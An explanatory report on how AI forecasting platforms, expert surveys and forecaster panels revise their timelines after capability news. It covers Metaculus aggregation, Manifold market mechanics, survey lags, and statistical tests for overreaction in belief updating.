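# How quickly forecasting platforms, expert surveys and forecaster panels revised their AI forecasts after capability news

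## The forecasts compared and how each one can change

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give either a date by which machines will reach some level of ability or a probability that they will reach it by a fixed date. Since 2016, several organisations have collected such forecasts from AI researchers, members of the public and people with a record of accurate prediction. Capability news is any model release, benchmark score or other result that tells forecasters something about what AI can do, such as OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some forecasts can change within hours of such news, but survey forecasts can change only when the survey is run again, and one gap between surveys lasted six years.

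Forecasters can revise for poor reasons, or fail to revise at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters tend to put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. The finding rests on a small set of old predictions, but if it holds, a forecast date can get later each year and give readers very little information about progress. That is a reason to study how forecasts move as well as the dates they give.

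Questions on the website Metaculus and markets on the website Manifold are continuous sources, where participants can change their forecasts on any day. Three others are snapshot sources, which record opinions in one period and then stop. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025.

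### The Metaculus community prediction

Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, lets anyone with an account forecast. Users do not trade, as they would in a market. For a yes/no question, they enter a probability. For a question about a date, they draw a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes.

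The number that journalists and researchers quote is normally the community prediction, a median of the users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus sets out the current rule in its own documentation:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person.
2. Number these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (n).
3. Give forecast number i a weight proportional to e^√i, so that newer forecasts weigh more.
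4. Combine the weighted forecasts. For a yes/no question the result is a weighted median. For a date question it is a blended curve, and the median date is the point by which that curve gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

As a rule of thumb, Metaculus says that on a question with n forecasters, roughly √n people have to make or update a forecast before the community prediction changes substantially. That is about 17 people for a question with 298 forecasters and about 42 for one with 1,800, so moving a crowd six times as large takes only about two and a half times as many people.

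A forecast √n places back in the queue, where n is the number of forecasters, has about 61% of the newest forecast's weight. The newest √n forecasts together hold about 40% of the total weight. That is 17 of 298 forecasters (6%) on the smaller question and 42 of 1,800 (about 2%) on the larger. If all 17 moved to dates earlier than anyone else's, the median would shift from halfway through the other forecasts to about one sixth of the way through them, counting from the earliest. The recent group would need about 23 people on the smaller question and 57 on the larger to hold half the weight and so set the median by themselves.

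A single outlier has little effect, since the newest forecast on a question with 298 forecasters carries about 3% of the weight. But for a while after a big model release, the community prediction mostly reflects the views of the people who chose to return to the question that day. They may be more excited by the news, or better informed about it, than the hundreds who didn't return.

Old forecasts lose weight as new ones arrive and eventually drop out. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user updates or reaffirms it. Users get an email reminder and can change the percentage in their settings. The default limit is about five weeks for a one-year question. For a question scheduled to run for thirty years, it is three years, so a forecast made before a major release can still count long after it. Many of the best-known AI questions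 are long, and for those the recency weights do more than withdrawal to keep the combined forecast current.

Withdrawal can also move the community prediction when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%, and the combined figure is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's forecast that comes from different people answering.

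Metaculus rewards accuracy with points, medals and, in some tournaments, cash. It uses "proper" scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability she believes. Its *Scores FAQ* explains why a forecaster's score isn't simply the probability she gave to what happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and reports a probability p has an expected score of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. That is highest when p is 100%, so she would do best by exaggerating.

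Scores also build up over the life of a question. In the documentation's five-day example, a forecaster who holds 80% throughout on a question that resolves Yes earns 14 points a day, 70 in all, on the score that measures her against a neutral baseline. A stale forecast therefore loses points each day it stands. But forecasters receive the points only when the question resolves. For a question about general AI, that could be many years after the forecast, so a user who skips an update this month sees no immediate loss.

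Some older articles quote a different number, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users with a statistical model as well as by recency. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. The simpler community prediction was almost as accurate on questions that resolved in 2021, with a Brier score (an average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.108 against 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction.

### How one trade moves a Manifold price

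Manifold is a prediction market that uses a play currency, mana. A YES share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price can be read as a probability. In a market at 40%, for example, a share costs about 0.40 mana. The last trade sets the current price, with no averaging of opinions.

Most trades on yes/no markets meet an automated market maker, a formula that always offers to buy or sell from a pool of YES and NO shares. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes the version that it introduced for markets created after 15 March 2022, which keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two pools constant. Manifold (2022) wrote the formula out in a design draft for another feature. If the pool holds L shares of each kind and the probability is p, a trader who spends b mana on YES receives y shares, where

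(b − y + L)^p × (b + L)^(1−p) = L

and the new probability is

p(b + L) / [(1 − p)(b − y + L) + p(b + L)].

In a market at 50% with 100 shares of each kind in the pool and no fees, a trader who spends 10 mana on YES gets about 19 shares and moves the price to 54.8%. A trader who spends 100 mana gets 150 shares and moves it to 80%. In a pool ten times as large, the same 100 mana moves the price only to 54.8%. The size of a jump therefore depends on the depth of the pool as well as how strongly the trader feels.

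Such jumps can happen even in a market with a long trading history. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains that past trades on yes/no markets do not directly add to liquidity, because earlier buyers of YES and NO have in effect paired off and their shares are locked in. A new trader needs someone willing to trade right now, either the market maker or another user with a limit order, which is a standing offer to trade at a stated price. Users can add liquidity by subsidising the pool.

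One person can therefore move a Manifold price at once, whereas moving a Metaculus forecast would take 17 or 42 people. Anyone who thinks the new price is wrong can move it back just as fast, but play money gives them only a weak reward for doing so. Suppose a market about the distant future stands at 40% and a trader is sure that 50% is right. She spends 0.40 mana on a share worth 0.50 on average, a gain of 25%. If the market takes ten years to resolve, she gains a little over 2% a year. She would do better in markets that settle next month, unless other traders soon agree with her and she can sell at a higher price.

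Real-money markets have the same problem with distant questions. Play money makes it worse, because a trader who corrects a neglected price earns only mana and a better standing on the site. Traders also risk no cash when they bid a price up an hour after a product launch. A small, thinly traded AI market can therefore jump too far on the day of the news or go unchanged for weeks, and its price history alone is not enough to tell which traders were paying attention.

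### Surveys, a tournament and a panel

AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals to take its surveys. Before 2023 it drew on two venues, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it expanded to six and contacted about 20,000 people, of whom 15% answered (Grace 2025, *FAQ*). The invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk are not especially likely to reply. Respondents are paid to answer, often $50, but their answers are not scored and they earn nothing extra for being right.

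The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes to answer. Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so a particular forecast is often based on far fewer people than the total surveyed. For timing questions, some respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and others give the probability that it will happen within fixed numbers of years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and takes the date at which the average reaches 50%.

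Grace describes the questions as almost entirely identical from one survey to the next, which makes changes over time easier to interpret. However, AI Impacts sends new invitations for each survey and reports the group's answer, so a shift can combine real changes of mind with changes in who responded. The move from two venues to six in 2023 is an obvious possible source of the latter. Response rates also differ between groups. In 2023, women responded at about 66% of the base rate and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at about 84%, and the second group expected advanced AI earlier than the rest. Grace argues that such biases are limited, partly because women made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Even so, it is hard to say with confidence what caused a shift of a year or two between surveys.

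Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people: 80 experts on AI and other possible catastrophes, and 89 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They forecast alone at first and then in teams, where they read and debated one another's reasons. The institute awarded prizes for accuracy on questions that would settle within a few years. For questions that would not settle for decades, it rewarded participants for predicting other groups' forecasts. It reported medians for experts and superforecasters separately. Participants could revise their forecasts during the tournament but not after October 2022.

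LEAP falls between a survey and a continuous forecast because it questions the same panel repeatedly. The panel began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and the institute reports each group separately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's first report, describes monthly surveys and names computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. The institute can measure how far individuals changed their views by comparing matched respondents, people who answered the same question in two waves. It can do this only for questions it asks again, and a wave can focus on new ones.

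An outside record will eventually settle many LEAP questions, but for others the institute uses a forecast of opinion. In one case it asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert answer was 23%. The discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. A panellist could raise her answer over time because she expects faster progress, or because she expects other panellists to describe the same progress more generously.

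### Field periods and revision lag

A snapshot from a survey or panel wave can reflect only news that came out before the end of its field period, the dates over which it collects answers. People outside the project can see the snapshot only once it is published.

| Snapshot source | Respondents | Field period | Publication date | Next repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 | 352 | May–June 2016 | May 2017 | 2022 |
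| AI Impacts 2022 | 738 | June–August 2022 | August 2022 | October 2023 |
| AI Impacts 2023 | 2,778 | October 2023 | January 2024 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts 2024 | 1,580 | December 2024 | September 2026 | None listed |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 | June–October 2022 | July 2023 | None; LEAP began in 2025 |
| LEAP, wave 8 | Experts, superforecasters and public panel | From 20 April 2026 into May | June 2026 | A later wave, if it repeats the question |

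AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the respondent totals for all four surveys but no dates for the 2024 survey, so the table's two dates for that survey are less certain than the rest. The delay in publishing the 2024 results was still at least ten months, because Grace described them as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025.

Revision lag is the time between capability news and the first published forecast that could reflect it. For a snapshot source, it depends on when the news breaks relative to the field period. If a company releases a model on the last day of the field period, at least some respondents can take it into account, and the lag is only the time the organisation needs to publish. If the release comes a day later, the lag lasts until the organisation publishes the results of its next survey.

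| Snapshot source | Lag for news at the end of the field period | Lag for news just after it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 | 11 months | About 6 years |
| AI Impacts 2022 | Under 1 month | 17 months |
| AI Impacts 2023 | 2 months | 34 months |
| AI Impacts 2024 | 21 months | 23 months by December 2026, and still growing |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 8 months | No repeat |
| LEAP, wave 8 | About 1 month | Until a later wave repeats the question |

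The 2023 survey came soonest after the 2022 one. Its AI Impacts summary appeared on 4 January 2024, 13 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The AI Impacts lag was about two years for o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as the first of the reasoning models (language models trained to work through long chains of steps before answering). By the time researchers' views from December 2024 were published, several newer generations of models were on sale.

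The Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release and four months after GPT-4's, but every forecast in them dates from October 2022 or earlier. A reader who goes by the publication date could easily assume that the forecasts took those systems into account.

News can arrive while a survey is open, even if the survey is short. The eighth wave of LEAP opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, near the end of the survey, the evaluation organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its time horizon benchmark, which measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The same wave included questions about that benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists who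 answered in April had different evidence from those who answered after 8 May, but the wave's median combines their answers without separating them.

Continuous sources have no field period, and their lag can be close to zero. One Manifold trader can reprice a market within minutes of an announcement. On Metaculus, the lag lasts until enough people return to the question, which may take days on a busy one.

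### Different milestones

The sources forecast different events. Metaculus has two questions that people often confuse. The one on weakly general AI requires a single system that can pass a modest conversational test, do well on a language-reasoning test and on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, and quickly learn an old Atari game. The one on general AI is much harder to meet. Its requirements include a two-hour conversation under hostile questioning, strong results across academic subjects and programming problems, and the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car.

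AI Impacts' main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its surveys also cover the full automation of labour, which concerns occupations rather than tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of their paper that the 2023 survey's forecast dates for the two milestones were decades apart, although the definitions seem similar. Wording alone can therefore shift a date by more than any model release is likely to. On Manifold, the user who creates a market writes its criteria, so two markets with similar titles can resolve differently.

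The useful comparison is between answers to the same question at different times, and Metaculus helps by discouraging changes to a question's wording once forecasting has opened. If Metaculus shows 2033 for general AI and a survey shows 2047 for HLMI, the gap does not show that one group is more excited than the other, because the questions differ. Even on the same question, shifts of equal length can take different amounts of evidence. Moving a median date from 2060 to 2055 takes much less evidence than moving one from 2032 to 2027, because a forecaster who is unsure about the 2050s has spread her probability thinly over many decades, so a small change in her expectations moves the median a long way.

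## How to tell a justified revision from an overreaction

When a forecast about AI moves ten percentage points in a day, observers usually can't check whether that was the right amount. The event may be decades away, and nobody knows what probability the evidence supported. Economists and psychologists partly get around this by studying the pattern of revisions. They compare a series of forecasts with the behaviour of an ideal forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for combining an existing belief with new evidence. Economists call such a forecaster "rational".

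A revision is an overreaction if it is so large that the forecast later tends to move back, and an underreaction if it is so small that the forecast tends to keep moving the same way.

### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI system will pass some test by 2030, but expects her forecast to be 40% next month. Her reason for expecting that is evidence she has today, so she should say 40% now. In general, a rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she may hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

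The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about AI risk, argues that nobody, including people who start from very low numbers, should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. If a forecaster at 2% saw a 60% chance of later reaching 4%, her average future forecast would be at least 2.4%, so her current forecast should already be at least that high.

The rule limits the average revision, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. A forecaster at 60% might have a two-thirds chance of rising to 65% and a one-third chance of dropping to 50%. She will probably go up, but the average of her possible forecasts is still 60%. Similarly, on a question with a deadline, such as whether a company will release a model before July, the probability should fall a little in each quiet week and jump to 100% if the release comes. A steady decline on one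 such question is therefore not a sign of a mistake.

Over many questions, upward and downward revisions should cancel out. If forecasts that rose this month tend to rise again next month, the forecasters underreacted, taking in only part of the news the first time. If forecasts that jumped after a release tend to fall back, they overreacted.

A practical weakness of this test is that someone has to choose the interval between readings, and a reversal that takes three months will hardly show up in a week-to-week comparison. The test also works best on temporary mistakes. Some forecasters give all news too much weight and never notice, so their forecasts contain no distinct correction to find.

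### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proposed a test that does not depend on the interval. It uses two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%.

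For a rational forecaster, the expected movement in her forecasts equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty. A forecaster who changes her mind because she is learning should therefore become more certain on average. If she swings back and forth and ends up no surer than before, she has probably been reacting to noise.

Consider a forecast that goes from 20% to 45% and then to 30%.

| Step | Movement | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
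|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 45% | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.2475 | −0.0875 | 0.15 |
| 45% to 30% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.21 | 0.0375 | −0.015 |
| Whole path | 0.085 | 0.16 | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.135 |

The forecaster moved by 0.085 and became less certain, so her excess movement is 0.085 − (−0.05) = 0.135.

For a revision from p to q, the excess (movement minus uncertainty reduction) simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so the average excess is zero. Excess is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so a group with high average excess tends to move its forecasts back towards 50%. A revision that starts at exactly 50% always has zero excess, even if it is unjustified.

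A rational forecaster can easily produce the path in the table. Suppose she is at 20% and waiting for a benchmark result. There is a 2/7 chance that the result will be good and move her to 45%, and a 5/7 chance that it will be poor and move her to 10%. Her expected forecast after the result is therefore 20%, as it should be. The good result gives an excess of 0.15 and the poor one an excess of −0.06, which cancel when weighted by their probabilities. An observer who looks only at the good result would find excess movement even though she updated correctly.

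This matters for AI forecasts because people tend to study the dramatic cases. Anyone who studies only the questions whose forecasts jumped after ChatGPT's release will find excess movement even if the forecasters were perfect.

Uncertainty drops to zero when a question resolves, so a forecast's expected movement over the question's whole life equals its uncertainty at the start. A forecast that starts at 50% should have a total movement of 0.25 on average. The essay *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies this to small revisions. A forecaster moving one point at a time from 50% would take about 2,500 steps to reach certainty, or four to five a week if the evidence arrived evenly over ten years. She could also get there in 25 steps of ten points. Both patterns add up to 0.25, and neither is more rational in itself.

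A single forecast path can be suspicious only if it is extremely volatile. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.18, by one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas. Reaching that total would take about 35 swings between 20% and 45%. A single path is never suspicious for moving too little, because a rational forecast may creep up to 100% in tiny steps when bad news that could have come on any day never does.

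The usual method is therefore to average excess movement over many forecasts and check whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin ask for a total movement of at least 3 across the set, which would take about 35 paths like the one in the table. When forecasters in their simulations gave evidence 20% too much weight, the test detected it in 62% of runs with 100 paths, compared with 14% for the best test based on whether successive revisions reverse.

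Many of the 35 AI questions moved on the same few days for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than 35 independent questions would. If GPT-4 had been a disappointment, those questions would all have moved the other way. A group of twenty questions that jump together after one release is therefore closer to one observation than to twenty.

#### Noise

Reporting errors also make the test more likely to find overreaction. If a reported probability differs from the real belief by a random error with variance σ², each step adds 2σ² to expected excess movement. An error with a standard deviation of one percentage point adds only 0.0002 a step, but over a year of daily readings this comes to 0.073, nearly half the expected movement of a forecast that starts at 20%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies tests of this kind to language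 models, shows that noise makes a rational agent look overreactive in both movement and drift.

Small play-money markets are especially noisy. Monthly readings help, since the rule holds for any interval and fewer readings let in fewer errors.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts of geopolitical events that 3,408 people made between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Reporting error alone could explain this only if the errors had a standard deviation of about 13 points for beliefs near 50%, which is implausible. The excess also seemed to be a personal trait, since people who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second.

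Across about 286,000 sports events, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only 4.6% too much, and 1.2% too much once the smallest trades were excluded. So individuals can overreact while the market that combines their bets hardly does. But Betfair's customers bet real money on games that end the same day, so the result may not carry over to a play-money market on general AI.

### Why median dates slip

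The movement test requires probabilities, but many of the best-known AI forecasts are dates. Dates are harder to judge, partly because they can move later even when there has been no surprising news.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving in any year. At the start of 2026, her median date is July 2032. If the year passes without the milestone and she still sees a 10% chance each year, her median at the start of 2027 is July 2033, even though her opinion of AI has not changed.

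| Start of year, if the milestone has not arrived | Median date | Probability by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | July 2032 | 52% |
| 2027 | July 2033 | 47% |
| 2028 | July 2034 | 41% |
| 2029 | July 2035 | 34% |

The probability for a fixed year also falls in quiet years, but it does not drift on average. At the start of 2026, the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the milestone will arrive that year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it won't, which would lower the probability to 47%. The average is 52%, which is where she started. Her median date, however, moves about 0.3 years later on average over the year, even counting the one case in ten in which the milestone arrives in 2026.

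Some decline in an unresolved question's probability is normal as time passes without the event. The expected decline is easy to calculate from the forecaster's own earlier probability curve, and only the rest reflects a change of mind.

When a year passes without the event, a forecaster's median date slips less if she had thought the event very unlikely that soon. The slip is roughly half the probability she had given the year just gone, divided by the probability she gives each year around her median. If she had put 1% on 2026 and about 4% on each year near 2045, a 2026 without the event moves her median later by an eighth of a year, or about six weeks. A slip of two years would need some other explanation.

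The "moving horizon" bias, in which AGI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away, is not proof of careless forecasting. A forecaster who always gave AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year would name a date about 20 years ahead every time, without any bias. However, that constant chance would be hard to defend after several years of rapid progress.

Revisions to a date are also harder to judge than revisions to a probability. A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, so a 50-point jump is always large. Augenblick and Rabin prove that expected values, such as a forecaster's average date for an event, have no such limit. However much a series of them swings, some rational forecaster could be very likely to produce it. To judge the swings, we need to know how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. If her standard deviation was 15 years, her squared revisions should add up to 225 on average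 by the time the event happens, the equivalent of nine revisions of five years each. If it was five years, they should add up to 25 on average, the equivalent of one such revision.

It is safest to convert forecast dates into probabilities for a fixed year. This is possible wherever the full probability distribution behind a Metaculus or AI Impacts date is public, but headlines usually give only the median.

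### Changed minds and changed groups

Every test so far assumes a single forecaster, but most published AI forecasts combine many people's views, so they can change when different people take part, even if nobody revises their own forecast.

Suppose 100 people answer a survey and their average forecast is 20%. In the next wave, 60 of them return and 40 newcomers replace the rest. The returning respondents averaged 20% before and average 22% now, while the newcomers average 35%. The group's average therefore rises 7.2 points, to 27.2%. Revisions by returning respondents account for 1.2 points of the rise (60% of the group × 2 points), and the composition effect accounts for the other 6 (40% of the group × the 15-point gap between the newcomers and the people they replaced).

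The matched respondents are the 60 who returned, and they show the 2-point change directly. They are an imperfect sample, because people who answer every wave may follow AI more closely than people who drop out. A change in the median does not divide as neatly into parts, so the best option is to report the matched group's median next to the full group's.

A change in who is forecasting can look like an overreaction. After a famous release, excited newcomers may enter high forecasts on a Metaculus question and never come back. The community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, so it rises when they arrive and falls as their forecasts age, even though nobody has revised a forecast.

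A group can also appear to underreact when every member revises correctly. If ten forecasters each move from 20% to 40% when they next visit the site, and one visits each day, their average rises two percentage points a day for ten days, and anyone watching could predict the next rise. Their slow return to the site delays the published number for readers who rely on it, but the delay is only weak evidence of how well they judged the news.

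Augenblick and Rabin found a hint that the type of participant matters. They excluded the tournament's final year, 2015, from their main analysis because the organisers had opened it to the general public. Those participants forecast more sporadically, and that year's data contain more excess movement. A rush of casual users after a product launch could have a similar effect on an AI question, so a crowd's forecasts might be jumpier in 2023 than in 2021.

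### Small steps and strong signals

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examines which revision habits go with accuracy, using data on 515 forecasters and 481 questions from the same tournament's four seasons. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and a typical revision was 20 points. Superforecasters made about five and moved 11 points at a time.

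Forecasters who revised often and in small steps were the most accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.292 on the version of the scale that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Those who made large, infrequent revisions scored 0.432. Frequent revisers started out no better than others but improved as a question went on. Forecasters who revised in small steps mostly had better forecasts from the beginning, so they had less to correct.

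Small revisions are a sign of skill, but copying them would not generally make forecasters more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, Brier scores became up to 4% worse. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by about 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, which suggests mild underreaction.

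Yet when they ran the Augenblick and Rabin test on the same data, they found too much movement on average, and only the forecasters who revised in small steps came close to the rational standard. Part of the reason for the opposite results may be that the recalculation scored only each person's last forecast, whereas the movement test counts every change along the way, including noise. Either way, relying on one test could lead to the wrong conclusion about a group of forecasters.

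These findings may not apply well to AI forecasts. The median question lasted 81 days. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that the results may not hold in areas where large shifts are much more common, such as clinical drug trials, where evidence arrives in a few highly informative steps. A major model release can be that kind of evidence, so a forecaster who moved 20 points on the day of a release may have been right to do so.

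People seem to overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked how likely it was that the card came from each. The decks held different proportions of spades and diamonds, so the experimenters knew exactly how far a card should move someone's estimate from 50%. People overreacted to cards that should have moved their estimate to less than 60%, and underreacted to cards that should have moved it past about 67%. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were.

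In a March 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to these answers. If S is the true strength of a signal, measured as the logarithm of the odds, people on average act as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. A card that should move someone from 50% to 55% moves them to about 56.5%, while one that should move them to 90% moves them only to about 83%. On average, people overreact to cards that should move them to less than 64% and underreact to stronger ones. The researchers think people can tell which way news points but are unsure how much it matters, so they treat all of it as moderately important.

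The pattern also appeared outside the card experiment. Basketball fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter of an imaginary game and underreacted to one in the fourth, when a basket predicts the winner far better. In sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and generally too little near the end.

For AI forecasts, this suggests that people will overreact to a routine benchmark score and underreact to a real breakthrough. It also suggests that they will revise forecasts about the 2040s too much, since most of today's news is weak evidence about that period. Both predictions assume that people notice the news and know which way it points, which is often not the case with AI. Some important results got little notice outside the field, and a disappointing product from one company may be weak evidence about the technology.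 *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a more recent model, in which the strength of a signal depends on several features of the situation. People who neglect only one feature still overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but if they neglect several, that pattern can disappear.

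## 2016 to October 2022: the years before ChatGPT

Between the spring of 2016 and the summer of 2022, AI went from beating a champion at the board game Go to writing readable essays and working code. Much of the progress came from large language models, which learn to predict text, especially GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. AI Impacts surveyed researchers at both ends of this period, and Metaculus users made forecasts throughout the last part of it. The researchers' main forecast hardly changed, while one Metaculus median moved by more than a decade three times.

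### Two surveys of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey by AI Impacts and its collaborators. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) answered. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, by 2061.

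In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers from the same two conferences, and 738 (17%) answered. Its first analysis, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), put the median date at 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) later revised it to 2060 because of small code changes and better data cleaning. The median date moved two years earlier in the first analysis and one year earlier in the second.

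The wait had dropped from 45 years to 37, which AI Impacts originally described as a timeline about eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed between the surveys.

A median date moves later when a milestone fails to arrive, so even a small move earlier required some evidence of faster AI progress. Suppose the 2016 respondents had put 5% on HLMI arriving within six years and 1% on each year around 2061. If they had learned nothing by 2022 except that HLMI had not arrived, their median would have moved about two and a half years later, to 2063. On those assumptions, six years of progress made the forecast about four years earlier than it would otherwise have been, which is still not much for a period that included GPT-3.

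The survey's other main forecast, the median date for the full automation of labour, moved in the opposite direction. It went from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, according to the journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper. Of the four specific occupations in the survey, respondents gave later automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, and an earlier date for AI researchers.

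*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers from late 2019, before GPT-3. Respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The survey used a different definition, "every or almost every" task that humans do, so the date isn't directly comparable with the AI Impacts dates. Forty-nine respondents had also answered in 2016 and could be matched across the two surveys, and their median date went from 2062 to 2076. The sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it gives no sign that these researchers had come to expect faster AI progress.

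The wording of the questions affected forecasts more than six years of news did. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some respondents when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their median answer was in 40 years. It asked others for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. AI Impacts gives both versions equal weight when it combines them.

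The forecast dates also depend on how the answers are combined. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reworked a later round of the survey by pooling the questions on tasks and occupations and using the median of the individual curves instead of their average. These changes moved the headline date by 26 years. AI Impacts used one method for both its 2016 and 2022 dates, so the comparison between them is fair, but the one-year change is much smaller than the uncertainty in either date.

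### Tasks that AI had already done

AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. It told respondents to count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the forecasts with events in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). Three judges helped him decide when AI had first done each task.

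| Task | Median date in 2016 survey | First achieved, by Alexander's grading | Median date in 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | 2026–27 |
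| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 | 2031 |

AI had already done the first three tasks in the table when the 2022 survey opened. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, the year the 2016 respondents had predicted, and all three judges agreed that this met the milestone. Yet the median respondent in 2022 thought AI would need another five years.

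Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it, which made the surveys comparable. They argue that AI researchers are not expert forecasters, and that large differences between respondents, and between versions of the same question, are signs of inaccuracy. Grace lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions among the survey's most serious limitations. Still, she and her colleagues think the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate.

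Averaging forecasts helps only if their errors point in different directions. In Alexander's comparison, AI achieved nine of the tasks earlier than the 2022 median date and none later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance that AI would succeed so early.

Respondents may have given late dates for tasks that AI had already achieved because they assumed that a task on a list of future milestones meant something harder. Alexander checked this explanation against five tasks that his judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than four months after the survey closed. No AI had publicly done those tasks when respondents answered, so the explanation doesn't apply to them, but the median forecasts were still four to ten years away. The survey also counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could finish it within a year, which makes the forecasts look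 worse.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. If they did this consistently, every predicted date would have been six years later in the second survey. The median task's date was three years later, halfway between that and no change. Dates moved later for 27 of the 32 tasks and earlier for 5.

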